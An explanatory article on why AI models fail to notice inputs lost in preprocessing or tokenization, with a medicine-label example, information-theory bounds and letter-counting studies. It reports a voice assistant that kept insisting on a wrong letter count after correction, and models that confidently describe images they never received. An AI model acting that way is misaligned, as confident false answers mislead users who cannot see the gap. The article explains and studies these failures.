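# Why AI models fail to notice inputs they cannot perceive

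## How inputs reach a model and where they are lost

Before an AI model processes a sentence, a photograph or a recording, other software converts it into numbers, and the model computes its answer from those numbers alone. The conversion can drop part of the input or make it hard for the model to recover. The model usually answers anyway, in wording as confident as when nothing is missing. Engineers call each kind of input, such as text, images, video or sound, a modality, and the conversion loses different information from each.

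In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three. It then correctly spelled the word aloud, with all four e's, but kept answering three after several corrections. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reported the exchange and an OpenAI employee's explanation that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but did not do so in this case.

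In the other failure, a model describes an image it never received. For example, someone asks for a description of a chest X-ray, but the upload failed or the person forgot to attach the file. The model describes the X-ray anyway and may go on to a diagnosis. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calls such a description a mirage when the model gives it without expressing doubt or admitting that it is assuming anything. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood. In a mirage, the whole conversation rests on the false premise that the model has received an image.

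These two answers went wrong at different points. In the X-ray case, the model never received an image. The voice model could produce the right spelling but still gave the wrong count, so the letters were not simply inaccessible to it. Telling such cases apart requires tracing the path from input to answer.

### From the input to the answer

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, describe an image's route through a model as a chain: preprocessing, division into tokens, a vision encoder, a projection into the language model, and the answer. They point out that a model capable of reasoning its way to the right answer may still fail because the evidence it needed was lost earlier in the chain. Text, video and sound take much the same route, with a few steps added or left out.

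Inputs from the physical world start with a sensor. A camera records light from one position during one exposure, so a photo of the front of a bottle leaves out the label on the back. A modern camera captures many millions of pixels, often far more than a model will receive. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) points out that the image sizes encoders use have not kept up with cameras. Typed text does not pass through a sensor, and its characters arrive exactly as the user typed them.

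Next, preprocessing software, which usually has no learned components, makes the file fit the model. For images, this mostly means shrinking them, by an amount that depends on the model and on a setting most users never change. The table shows what happens to a 4K screenshot (3840 × 2160 pixels) under the rules in Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, and OpenAI's corresponding guide.

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Share of the original pixels |
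|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 | 100% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 45% |
| Other Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 2% |

Small print that is 12 pixels tall in the screenshot shrinks to under 5 pixels in the third row and under 2 in the last, where no letter shapes survive. Other information is lost at any image size. Claude models receive only the first frame of an animated image, and neither company's models receive the metadata stored with a file, such as the date and place of a photograph.

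Video input loses whole moments as well as detail. By default, Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second, and Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail at this rate. An event that lasts a fifth of a second and happens at a random moment has a one in five chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Otherwise, nothing in the frames the model receives shows that the event happened. Gemini also reduces the soundtrack to a single channel, which removes the difference between left and right.

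A model accepts a limited number of tokens, and some services cut whatever exceeds the limit, so long texts can lose whole passages. Google Cloud's reference page *TextEmbeddingPredictionParams* describes a service that turns passages into lists of numbers for search and, by default, silently cuts off over-long input. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a more selective method for chat, in which the software breaks documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. Either way, unless a developer adds a note, nothing in the text the model receives shows that anything was removed.

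A loss at this stage is easy to catch because the preprocessing software has both the original file and the reduced version. Later stages receive only the reduced version. Google Cloud lets developers choose to get an error message instead of having the input silently cut, and Anthropic offers the same choice for oversized images.

Text then goes to a tokenizer, a program that splits it into chunks called tokens, drawn from a fixed list. In OpenAI's example, " tokenization" splits into " token" and "ization", while a short common word like " the" is a single token that includes the space in front. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. Every token has a number, and the model receives the number instead of the letters. It uses the number to look up a row of values in an embedding table, which has one row for each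 possible token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) uses a toy version with 65 tokens and 65 rows. Training sets the values in each row, and they come to reflect the contexts in which the token occurs, but nobody writes the token's spelling into them.

An encoder, in the broad sense, is the part of a system that turns raw text, pixels or sound into the numbers that later stages use. For text, the tokenizer and the embedding table do this job. Pixels and sound waves do not come in ready-made chunks as text does, so a trained network usually converts them. For images, the system divides the picture into square patches, 28 by 28 pixels for Claude and 32 by 32 for recent OpenAI models, and a vision encoder typically computes a list of numbers for each patch. A smaller connecting network may then reduce the number of patches. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes how this network in Qwen2.5-VL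 merges every four neighbouring patches into one. Systems convert sound in a similar way. Google's service, for example, turns each second of a video's soundtrack into 32 tokens.

Some current models have no separate vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) lists Gemma 4 12B among them. In these models, the patches go into the language model after only a light conversion, and the language model has to learn to do the encoder's work itself. The image shrinking and frame sampling still happen before that conversion.

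The encoder turns an input into a representation, a set of numbers from which the model computes all its later output. A language model processes these numbers in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state (*CueClash* (2026) gives a similar definition). Information from the question and the picture comes together in these layers. Later layers can combine and reweigh what earlier ones pass on, but they cannot consult the original file.

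From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. There is always a next token to pick, so a missing photograph does not stop the process, and by default no separate channel carries a warning. The model will write that it received no image only if those words are more probable than the opening of the description the user asked for.

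Many current systems repeat this process before they answer. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) studies models that select a region of an image, enlarge it and examine the result. In Google's newer "agentic" video mode, the model similarly requests further stretches of the video and adjusts the frame rate to the question. Another pass adds nothing to the scene, but it may preserve detail that the first pass lost. Something has to prompt it, though. The wording of the question or a fixed rule may do so, but a detail that vanished completely on the first pass cannot.

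### Four gaps that look alike from outside

Suppose a program halves the width and height of a picture by replacing each block of four pixels with their mean, as a function in the image library scikit-image does. One block, part of a fine checkerboard, has the brightness values 0, 200, 200 and 0. Another, from a plain grey card, has 100, 100, 100 and 100. Both become one pixel with the value 100. A whole checkerboard and a whole grey card shrink to the same image, so the information that distinguished them is erased, and nothing computed from that image can tell them apart. Commercial services may use smoother resizing methods, which make other pairs of pictures coincide, but reducing the number of pixels always makes some pairs coincide. A weaker form of this loss is probably more common in practice, where two inputs produce numbers that differ too little to affect the answer.

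A token that stands for several letters is a different case. The model behind ChatGPT receives "München" as a single chunk, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The token's number settles the spelling completely, since the tokenizer can turn it back into seven letters without error. But the number contains no letters, much as a library's shelf mark contains no title, and the model has no copy of the catalogue to look things up in. It must have learned the spelling from its training text. This is indirectly encoded information: the input fixes it, and a reader needs a key to get it out. LMU Munich also reports a way of converting existing models to read text byte by byte, roughly one letter at a time, which makes the key unnecessary; such models have not yet become a practical alternative to the usual kind. Having the key does not guarantee a right answer either, as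 the voice model showed when it spelled "seventeen" and miscounted it. (A voice model may also take in the word as sound, in which case written letters were never part of its input.)

Information can also be present in a model's representation without affecting its answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with two pictures of an ostrich, one ordinary and one edited to have three legs. Suppose the model answers "two" when asked how many legs the animal has in each picture, even though its hidden states for the second contain the information needed to count three. The third leg is then unused information. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between what the vision encoder represents and what the language model writes.

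To find out whether the hidden states contain information about the third leg, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that tries to read the leg count from them. *CueClash* argues that if such a simple program succeeds, the information is available, whether or not the model uses it. The boundary with indirect encoding is not sharp, because a probe learns its own key for decoding the hidden states from its training examples, and the model may never have learned that key. Available information is unused if the model's answer stays the same when the detail changes.

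The last case is an absent input, as when a user asks "What breed is the dog in this photo?" but forgets to attach the photo. The model receives the question but no image tokens, and no encoder has discarded anything. In principle, this should be the easiest gap to detect, because the absence is plain from what the model received. Truncation that removes a document's final pages is harder to detect, since the remaining text may look complete.

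Strictly speaking, a model cannot perceive an input only when the information has been erased. In the other cases the information is still available. A model may have learned how "München" is spelled, its hidden states contain the ostrich's third leg, and the lack of image tokens shows that the photo is missing. The person who asked can't see these differences. They read that the checkerboard is a grey card, that "seventeen" has three e's, that the ostrich has two legs, or that the dog is a beagle, and each answer is as well-formed as a correct one and has the same tone. The errors need different fixes. More careful reasoning might correct the count of letters or legs, but it cannot recover the checkerboard, which requires another look at the original picture.

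### Noticing, knowing and saying

A system notices a gap in its input, in a sense that does not require awareness, if the gap changes its internal numbers in a way that can affect what it does next. By this standard, a model has something to notice when it receives a question without the photo, but not when a checkerboard reaches it as a plain grey square.

Knowing that one misperceives a certain kind of input does not reveal when it is happening. A man with red-green colour blindness may understand his condition and refuse to sort wires by colour, but when a red wire and a green wire look alike to him, he has no sensation of the difference. Model developers publish general warnings of this kind. OpenAI advises enlarging small text before sending an image, and Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with images under 200 pixels and may miscount large numbers of small objects. A model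 could recite both warnings and still misread the next receipt without expressing doubt, because neither warning identifies which receipts it will misread.

General knowledge of this kind is still useful, because a rule such as "enlarge small print", "spell the word out before counting" or "check that a file arrived" works without any signal from the particular input. Following the rule takes extra effort on all the inputs that were already fine. A model might also rightly hesitate over one blurred scan while having no general idea of what its encoder loses.

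When a system confidently describes a missing photo, it may have failed to detect that the photo was missing, or it may have detected this and not reported it. The model's hidden states may well differ depending on whether a question comes with a photo, but training may still have favoured a full description over the reply that there is no photo. The two failures produce the same transcript but need different fixes. If nothing in the system registers the absence, developers have to add a signal, perhaps through a simple check in the surrounding software. If the signal exists but the answer doesn't reflect it, they need to train or instruct the model to report it. They can start to distinguish the two failures by asking the model directly whether it received a photo, or by training a probe to look for the difference in its hidden states.

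## Why a lost difference produces no error signal

A probe that can detect a missing photo cannot tell a checkerboard from a grey card when both shrink to the same image. Call the two pictures x₁ and x₂, and let f be all the processing before the model starts computing its answer, so that f(x) is the picture's representation. Because the shrunken images are identical, f(x₁) = f(x₂). Anything the system computes afterwards is a function g of the representation, so the result is the same for both pictures: g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)).

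The function g can be anything computed from the representation, such as the probability of the word "grey", a confidence score, or an anomaly detector's score. It can also be the probability of each possible reply to "Are you sure there is no pattern?" Many models choose their words partly at random, so two replies may differ, but these probabilities are the same for both pictures. Over many repetitions, doubtful replies would be no more common for the checkerboard than for the card. An alarm for lost patterns would also be a function of the representation, so it would go off equally often for both. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning applied to the same representation would change g but still not distinguish the two pictures.

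The argument requires that the model get information about the picture only through the representation. Software could supply more by adding a note that it had shrunk the picture from 4,000 pixels across to 500. The note would be useful, but it would be the same for a checkerboard as for a plain card of the same size. The model could infer from it that fine detail may be gone, but not whether there had been any.

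### How much a later score can carry

Many losses are less clean than this one and leave a faint hint of the difference in the representation. Information theory covers these cases with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be the input, Z its representation and S any score that the system computes from Z. The chain X → Z → S means that S depends on X only through Z. The data-processing inequality then states:

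I(X; S) ≤ I(X; Z)

In words, a score cannot contain more information about the input than the representation it came from. The same holds for any feature D of the input, such as whether the picture has a pattern: I(D; S) ≤ I(D; Z). If the representation contains no information about the pattern, the right-hand side is zero, so the left must be too. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) conclude in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a detector cannot use such a representation to reduce its uncertainty at all. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so later stages can still fail to use information that the representation does contain, as with the ostrich's third leg.

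When two representations are very close but not identical, a cruder bound is often enough. If they differ by a distance of 0.0001 and the later stages magnify differences at most tenfold, a confidence score changes by at most 0.001, say from 0.900 to 0.901, which nobody would notice.

When two different inputs become exactly identical, this seems to happen before they reach the language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models, the standard kind, give different sequences of tokens different representations. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no two sequences with the same representation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities, with the caveat that the proof assumes exact numbers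 while real models store rounded ones. The proof applies only to tokens, so image resizing, frame sampling or truncation can still remove a difference beforehand. It also doesn't guarantee that a surviving difference affects the answer.

### Ninety per cent confident and wrong a hundred times

Suppose a clinic sends a model 1,000 scanned medicine labels and asks for the dose. The dose is 15 mg (label 1) on 900 of them and 1.5 mg (label 0) on the other 100, but shrinking the scans erases the decimal point. For simplicity, suppose also that all 1,000 scans end up with the same representation.

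The best the model can do is answer "15 mg" every time with 90% confidence. It is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, because 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct. But it is wrong on all 100 labels with a decimal point, and it is 90% confident in those answers too.

If the clinic wants to pull out the bad readings for a human check, the model's representation can't help. Any score computed from it has the same value for all 1,000 scans, so a cut-off flags all of them or none. Flagging 200 scans at random would catch about 20 of the 100 misreadings, which is the same 10% error rate as in the unflagged scans. A model that could detect the decimal point would be right every time with a confidence of 1.0. Both models would be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test would not distinguish them.

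Yang and colleagues use a classical result, Fano's inequality, to set a floor under the error rate. When there are only two possible answers, it reduces to

H(error) ≥ H(label) − I(label; representation)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. A 90/10 split has an uncertainty of 0.469 bits, and the representation supplies none of the missing information, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong must be at least 0.469 bits. That rules out any error rate below 10%. Always answering "15 mg" already reaches this floor, so no cleverer reader of the same representation could beat it.

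The clinic can still use the 0.9 to decide whether to rely on the model. If a wrong dose does more than nine times as much harm as a right reading does good, the clinic should not rely on the model for any of these labels. It would then have to read them all by hand, including the 900 that the model had got right. Like the developers' general warnings, the 0.9 justifies caution about the whole pile but cannot identify which scans are bad.

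### What training can reveal

The model can learn to give 15 mg a probability of 0.9 without detecting a decimal point, provided it is trained on the true doses. A common training penalty, the log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives 15 mg a probability of 0.5, its average penalty over the 1,000 labels is 1 bit. At 0.9 the average falls to 0.469 bits, and at 0.99 it rises back to 0.68 because the penalty on the 100 labels with a different dose becomes so large. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.9 and then makes no further progress.

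The lost decimal point leaves behind this error that never falls. The error reflects the whole class of scans, and other causes could produce a similar one, such as disagreement among the people who labelled the training data or randomness in the outcome. One way to tell these causes apart is to test whether the network can memorise its training data. A large enough network can usually memorise even random labels when its examples have different representations, and its training error then falls towards zero. It cannot do this when the representations are identical, however long it trains.

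The loss can in principle be measured exactly. Yang and colleagues call a representation z sufficient for predicting y if the original input x would add no information about y, which they write as I(x; y | z) = 0. For the medicine labels this quantity is 0.469 bits, since the original scan would fully determine the dose. But measuring it takes the original scans, or at least the true doses, and the model has neither once it is in use. Besides teaching caution, feedback during training may correct the loss if a trained encoder caused it, because the penalty can push that encoder to keep the decimal point. But if a fixed resizing step removed the point, training on the shrunken scans cannot restore it.

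All of this depends on the feedback containing the difference. Suppose the clinic saves money by having its labellers work from the shrunken scans. They write "15 mg" on all 1,000, and the model learns to give the same answer with confidence close to 1. Its training error falls to almost nothing, which usually indicates successful training, but 100 of its answers are wrong. Training also produces no error signal for the loss when the task never depends on the lost feature, because the model can reach its best possible score without it. Yang and colleagues base a theorem about detectors of unfamiliar inputs on this point.

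After training, feedback often stops. Most users do not report misread labels, and the model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers. If the clinic then opens a children's ward and half of the next 1,000 labels call for 1.5 mg, the representation does not change and the model's confidence stays at 0.9, even though it is wrong 500 times. Independent records of what happened to patients could expose the problem, but only if someone compares them with the model's answers.

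Other inputs can sometimes provide information about the lost difference. Suppose a typed note with each scan includes the ward, and in the original batch 80 of the 100 low doses and 45 of the 900 high ones come from the children's ward. The probability of a low dose is then 64% when the note mentions that ward and about 2% when it does not. A model that has learned this pattern from correct labels can answer "1.5 mg" for the children's ward and "15 mg" for the others, which cuts its errors from 100 to 65. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it now applies to the scan and note together. The model is guessing from the ward without perceiving any decimal points, and it now gets 45 labels wrong that it used to get right.

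### Blanks in a survey

Statisticians face a related problem when people skip survey questions. Those who skip a question may differ from those who answer it, and they may differ in the very answer they withheld. Statisticians call the data missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on answers they can see, and missing not at random if it also depends on the hidden answer.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the observed data alone cannot settle which of the two is true. Their construction starts with any fitted model in which blanks depend on hidden answers and splits it into factors:

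f(seen answers | pattern of blanks) × f(pattern of blanks) × f(hidden answers | seen answers, pattern of blanks)

The observed data contain no information about the factor for the hidden answers, so its form comes entirely from the statistician's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with a version in which the hidden answers depend on the seen answers but not on the pattern of blanks, which gives a missing-at-random model. To compare either model with the data, a statistician adds up the probabilities of all possible hidden answers, and these sum to one in both models. The two models therefore fit the data equally well, although they can predict very different hidden answers.

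A survey that the Slovenian government ran in late 1990, a month before a vote on independence, illustrates this. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, because staying at home would count as a no. Of 2,074 respondents, 1,439 answered yes to both questions, and many others answered "don't know" to at least one. Support could therefore range from 69.4%, if all the unclear cases were noes, to 90.4%, if they were all yeses. One analysis that allowed the chance of a missing answer to depend on the answer itself estimated support at 78.2%, while two that assumed answers were missing at random estimated 88.3% and 89.2%. In the actual vote, support was 88.5%.

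Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting from the missing-at-random assumption. One referendum is weak evidence for a general rule, and it took the vote to separate the estimates, since models that matched the survey answers perfectly still disagreed. Their theorem still lets a statistician who has good reason to trust one family of models use the data to favour one member of that family over another, but the data cannot show that the family is right.

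Two different populations can produce the same table of survey answers, just as two different pictures can produce the same representation, and every calculation made from the table then gives the same result for both populations. The statistician has one advantage over the model, because a blank in a survey is visible, whereas the shrunken scan has no gap where the decimal point used to be.

### Being unaware of a possibility

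The model that gave 15 mg a probability of 0.9 still gave 1.5 mg some probability, while the model trained on the labellers' mistakes gave it almost none. Economists and logicians make a similar distinction between uncertainty and unawareness. *Awareness*, a survey by Schipper (2014), describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

The state-space model, the standard way to represent knowledge, has trouble representing this kind of ignorance. It starts from a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. For each state, it specifies which states an agent considers possible, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. In the usual version, the states fall into separate groups, and the agent can tell which group it is in but not which state. The checkerboard and the grey card would belong to one group. It follows that whenever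 the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know. An agent that confused the two pictures would therefore know that it could not tell them apart, but an AI model that confidently reports a grey card lacks this knowledge.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) examined whether looser versions do better. In its example, a dog barks if a man breaks in and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. On a quiet night Watson hears nothing but fails to conclude that nobody came, so he still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a dog intruder, or no intruder. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it. This looks like unawareness, but the model also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of this possibility, which makes no sense.

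They then proved that the trouble is general, using three conditions on unawareness:

- **Plausibility:** an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it happened, and does not know that he does not know.
- **KU introspection:** an agent never knows that he is unaware of a specific event.
- **AU introspection:** an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

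The proof starts with an agent who is unaware of an event E. Let U be the event that he is unaware of E. By AU introspection he is unaware of U, so by plausibility he does not know that he does not know U. But by KU introspection he never knows U, so "he does not know U" is true in every state, and he fails to know it. Standard models usually assume that agents know everything that is true in every state, and under that assumption nobody can be unaware of anything. If one assumes instead that agents know whatever follows from an event they know, an agent who is unaware of one event knows nothing.

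Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using states as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's own. An analyst can list the checkerboard and the card as two states even if the agent cannot represent the difference. To fix this, Dekel and colleagues suggest adding subjective states, in which a proposition the agent has never thought of is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a generalised model that allows for unawareness among several people. It uses multiple state spaces, some of which describe the world in more detail than others.

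Some researchers dispute that the standard model must be abandoned. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, object that Dekel and colleagues impose their conditions on every state, including states that only describe what the agent considers possible. Fritz and Lederman require the conditions only in the states that represent real situations, and they construct a three-state model in which the agent is unaware of something without contradiction. They also prove a new impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. That assumption seems right for some kinds of awareness and doubtful for others. They argue that attending to something, having the concepts to think of it and being able to process it are different abilities, and that the standard model may work for some of them. Rathke (2024), in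 *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, proposes a new definition of knowledge that allows for unawareness within the standard model.

These disputes do not rule out a person knowing that he is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, give the example of a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of helpful treatments that she is not. She cannot name the treatments, since naming one would make her aware of it. An earlier version of their logic could express her knowledge that there are facts she is unaware of, but it could not describe a doctor who was unsure whether she was missing anything. The revised version can, because it lets the vocabulary differ between possible worlds.

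Grant and Quiggin (2012) show in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* that players in their model of games cannot deduce that there are propositions of which they are unaware, but can support the idea by induction. Everyone has been surprised by possibilities they had never considered and can see that other people overlook things. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people may reasonably respond with rules of thumb, such as avoiding the kinds of actions that, judging from experience, will have unforeseen consequences.

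Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how a decision-maker could put numbers on outcomes she has not thought of. They imagine two medicines, each of which may succeed or fail, and add a third outcome, "none of the above", for side effects that nobody has thought of. This raises the number of possible states from four to nine. The decision-maker can assign a probability to the five new states and a value to the unknown outcome, low if she fears surprises and high if she welcomes them. A clinic could similarly reserve a little probability for errors it has not imagined in its scans, but the amount would be the same for every scan with the same representation. New discoveries may raise or lower that probability. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought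 to ask.

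## Letters hidden inside tokens

Unlike the decimal point in the clinic's scans, which was lost before the model received them, the letters of a typed word are preserved in its tokens. But, as with "München", the model can use those letters only if it has learned how its tokens are spelled. The evidence only partly supports the widely held view that this is why language models miscount the r's in "strawberry", their best-known mistake.

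### From letters to tokens

Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single characters and finds the two that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text. It joins them into a new unit, adds the unit to its list and searches again, treating the new unit like any other. Engineers stop it when the list is long enough. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4o's list at about 200,000 tokens. Because the algorithm forms tokens by frequency, GPT-4o has a single token for "measurement" but splits "girlfriend" into "girl" and "friend".

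When a new word arrives, the tokenizer starts from its characters and repeats the joins in the order in which it learned them. A simplified version for "strawberry" looks like this:

| Join | Result |
|---|---|
| none yet | s t r a w b e r r y |
| s + t | st r a w b e r r y |
| e + r | st r a w b er r y |
| a + w | st r aw b er r y |
| st + r | str aw b er r y |
| er + r | str aw b err y |
| err + y | str aw b erry |
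| b + erry | str aw berry |

No other join on the list fits, so the word becomes three tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows that other models split the same word differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits the 28-letter word "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok each split it into five. Even within one model, capitalizing a letter in a word, misspelling it or adding a space before it can change the split.

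The three tokens' numbers, say 496, 675 and 15717, determine the word's spelling and therefore how many times a letter appears in it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the tokens, which here is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. For 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 5.2 million small numbers, which is not much for a network with billions of adjustable values. But the model has to work out these counts from its training text.

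Some text processing does erase characters. The "uncased" version of BERT, a language model from 2018, converts capitals to lower case and strips accents, so "Polish" and "polish" become the same tokens. Other software standardises unusual characters and may turn a raised 2 into an ordinary one, so 10² becomes 102. A tokenizer may also replace any character missing from its list with a general marker for "unknown", which makes all such characters identical. The tokenizers of GPT models avoid these losses because they can reproduce any input exactly.

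### What models learn about spelling

Researchers first looked for spelling in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. They kept related words together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe tested on "berries" had not been trained on "berry". On a scale where guessing scores about 50 and a perfect score is 100, the probes scored 93.7 with embeddings from GPT-J, the best of the models tested, and 48 when random numbers replaced the embeddings.

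Part of this knowledge comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs has also learned something about their letters. A probe that received only grammatical features did better than chance but worse than one that read GPT-J's embeddings. Kaushal and Mahowald also considered whether models learn first letters from alphabetical lists. Such lists seem to explain at most a small part of the knowledge, because the probes found second letters almost as often as first ones (94.5% against 95.2%). Kaushal and Mahowald argue that variation in how related strings split into tokens also helps. A model trained on the same word sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces may learn that the pieces make up the word.

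However, to count the r's in "berry", a model needs to know more than whether the word contains an r. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) used a harder test, in which probes had to identify the letter at each of the first five positions. They tested four models, each with around seven billion parameters (adjustable values), on tokens of at least five letters. For three of the models, the probes identified the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later position. For the fourth model, Amber, the probes were much less accurate even on the first letter.

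Yet after a few examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, and Amber spelled 59%. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the embedding holds only part of the spelling and later layers reconstruct the rest. When they probed those layers, accuracy rose sharply at a certain depth, which in LLaMA3-8B was about 45% of the way through. But the probes read the model's state just before it wrote each letter, so the result shows that a model can assemble a spelling while writing it. It doesn't show how much of the spelling is available when someone asks for a letter count.

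In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models with two to nine billion parameters 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The true answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

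Probes nevertheless recovered the right count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, and could do so even when the model's answer was wrong. The signal was weaker at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues also checked what each layer would have answered if the model had stopped there, and found that the last layers made the right count less likely and the stock answer more likely. In the small Qwen model they studied most closely, the final layer alone raised the probability of "1" by about 30%.

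The correct count therefore seems to be present in the models but unused, like the ostrich's third leg. Some of the 80% may reflect what the probes learned in training rather than information in the models, since each probe was trained on thousands of labelled words. The test words were new to the probes, but they shared word endings and other regularities with the training words. The experiment also required an answer in a single step, which people who use these models rarely do.

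### Spelling the word out

When a model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", its input then includes ten tokens that each stand for one letter. There are few such tokens to learn, and practically every model knows which letter each one represents. The model no longer needs to know that "berry" contains two r's, because each r is now a separate token. It still needs to know the spelling, but it can retrieve one letter at a time, which Hiraoka and Inui's models did well. A user can get the same effect by typing the word with spaces between the letters.

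In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2025) compared several remedies for miscounting and found that reasoning before answering was the most robust, ahead of extra training and worked examples. They also rejected the idea that such failures are built into language models.

Even if the model spells the word out first, it may misspell it and count the wrong letters, or spell it correctly and still miscount, as the voice model did with "seventeen". Something also has to prompt the model to spell, because nothing about the token for "berry" signals that its letters are hidden. A fixed rule to spell before counting is enough for that. A later section covers whether a model can tell which words it would get wrong.

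### Testing the tokenization explanation

If tokens caused the miscounts, the way a word is split should affect how often models get it wrong. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters on seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell out the string first. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. The table shows how strongly various properties correlated with correct answers from GPT-4o, the best of the seven. A value of 0 means no relation, and a negative value means accuracy fell as the property rose.

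| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer itself | −0.34 | −0.13 |
| Length of the word | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Number of tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average letters per token | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | not applicable | −0.26 |

For counting, the true count mattered most, and how the word was split into tokens hardly mattered. For position, the length of the token containing the letter mattered most, which fits the idea that long tokens hide the order of their letters. Most of the other models showed the same pattern for counting, with Llama-3.3-70B as the clear exception.

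The correlation with the true count could come from models guessing low rather than from difficulty with large numbers. Most letters in a short word occur once, so a model that always answered "one" would be right on those and wrong on all the rest. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to undercount, and that the small Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B at counting letters, 72% to 62%. Both results would make sense if some of the models are guessing low, as the Qwen and Gemma models tested by Datta and colleagues did.

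The study also cannot show what would happen without tokens, because every word in it went through a tokenizer, and words of ten letters or fewer do not vary much in how many tokens they take. The study does count against the claim that a word is hard because it splits into a particular number of tokens, but all the words may still be harder than they would be if the model received them letter by letter.

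In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view. Their benchmark has 35,927 questions in English, Chinese and Korean. One of its ten tasks is to count the parts of a written unit, such as the letters in an English word or the components of a Chinese character. People scored 98% on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 78%, o3 75% and GPT-4.1 49%. Zhao and colleagues see such scores as strong support for "tokenizer blindness", the hypothesis that models fail because tokens don't give them direct access to characters.

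Low scores alone cannot establish the cause, and *TASE* did not compare different tokenizers. Some of its results fit the hypothesis poorly. Zhao and colleagues gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B extra training on similar questions, and its score for counting parts rose from 21% to 32% with the same tokenizer. Instructions to think step by step raised o1-mini's average over all ten tasks from 25% to 37%, though they did almost nothing for a weaker model, Doubao-lite. The models also did badly at recognising characters drawn as grids of ones and zeros, where o3 scored 27% and people 96%. That task requires reading a two-dimensional pattern from lines of text, so the failure may have little to do with letters inside tokens.

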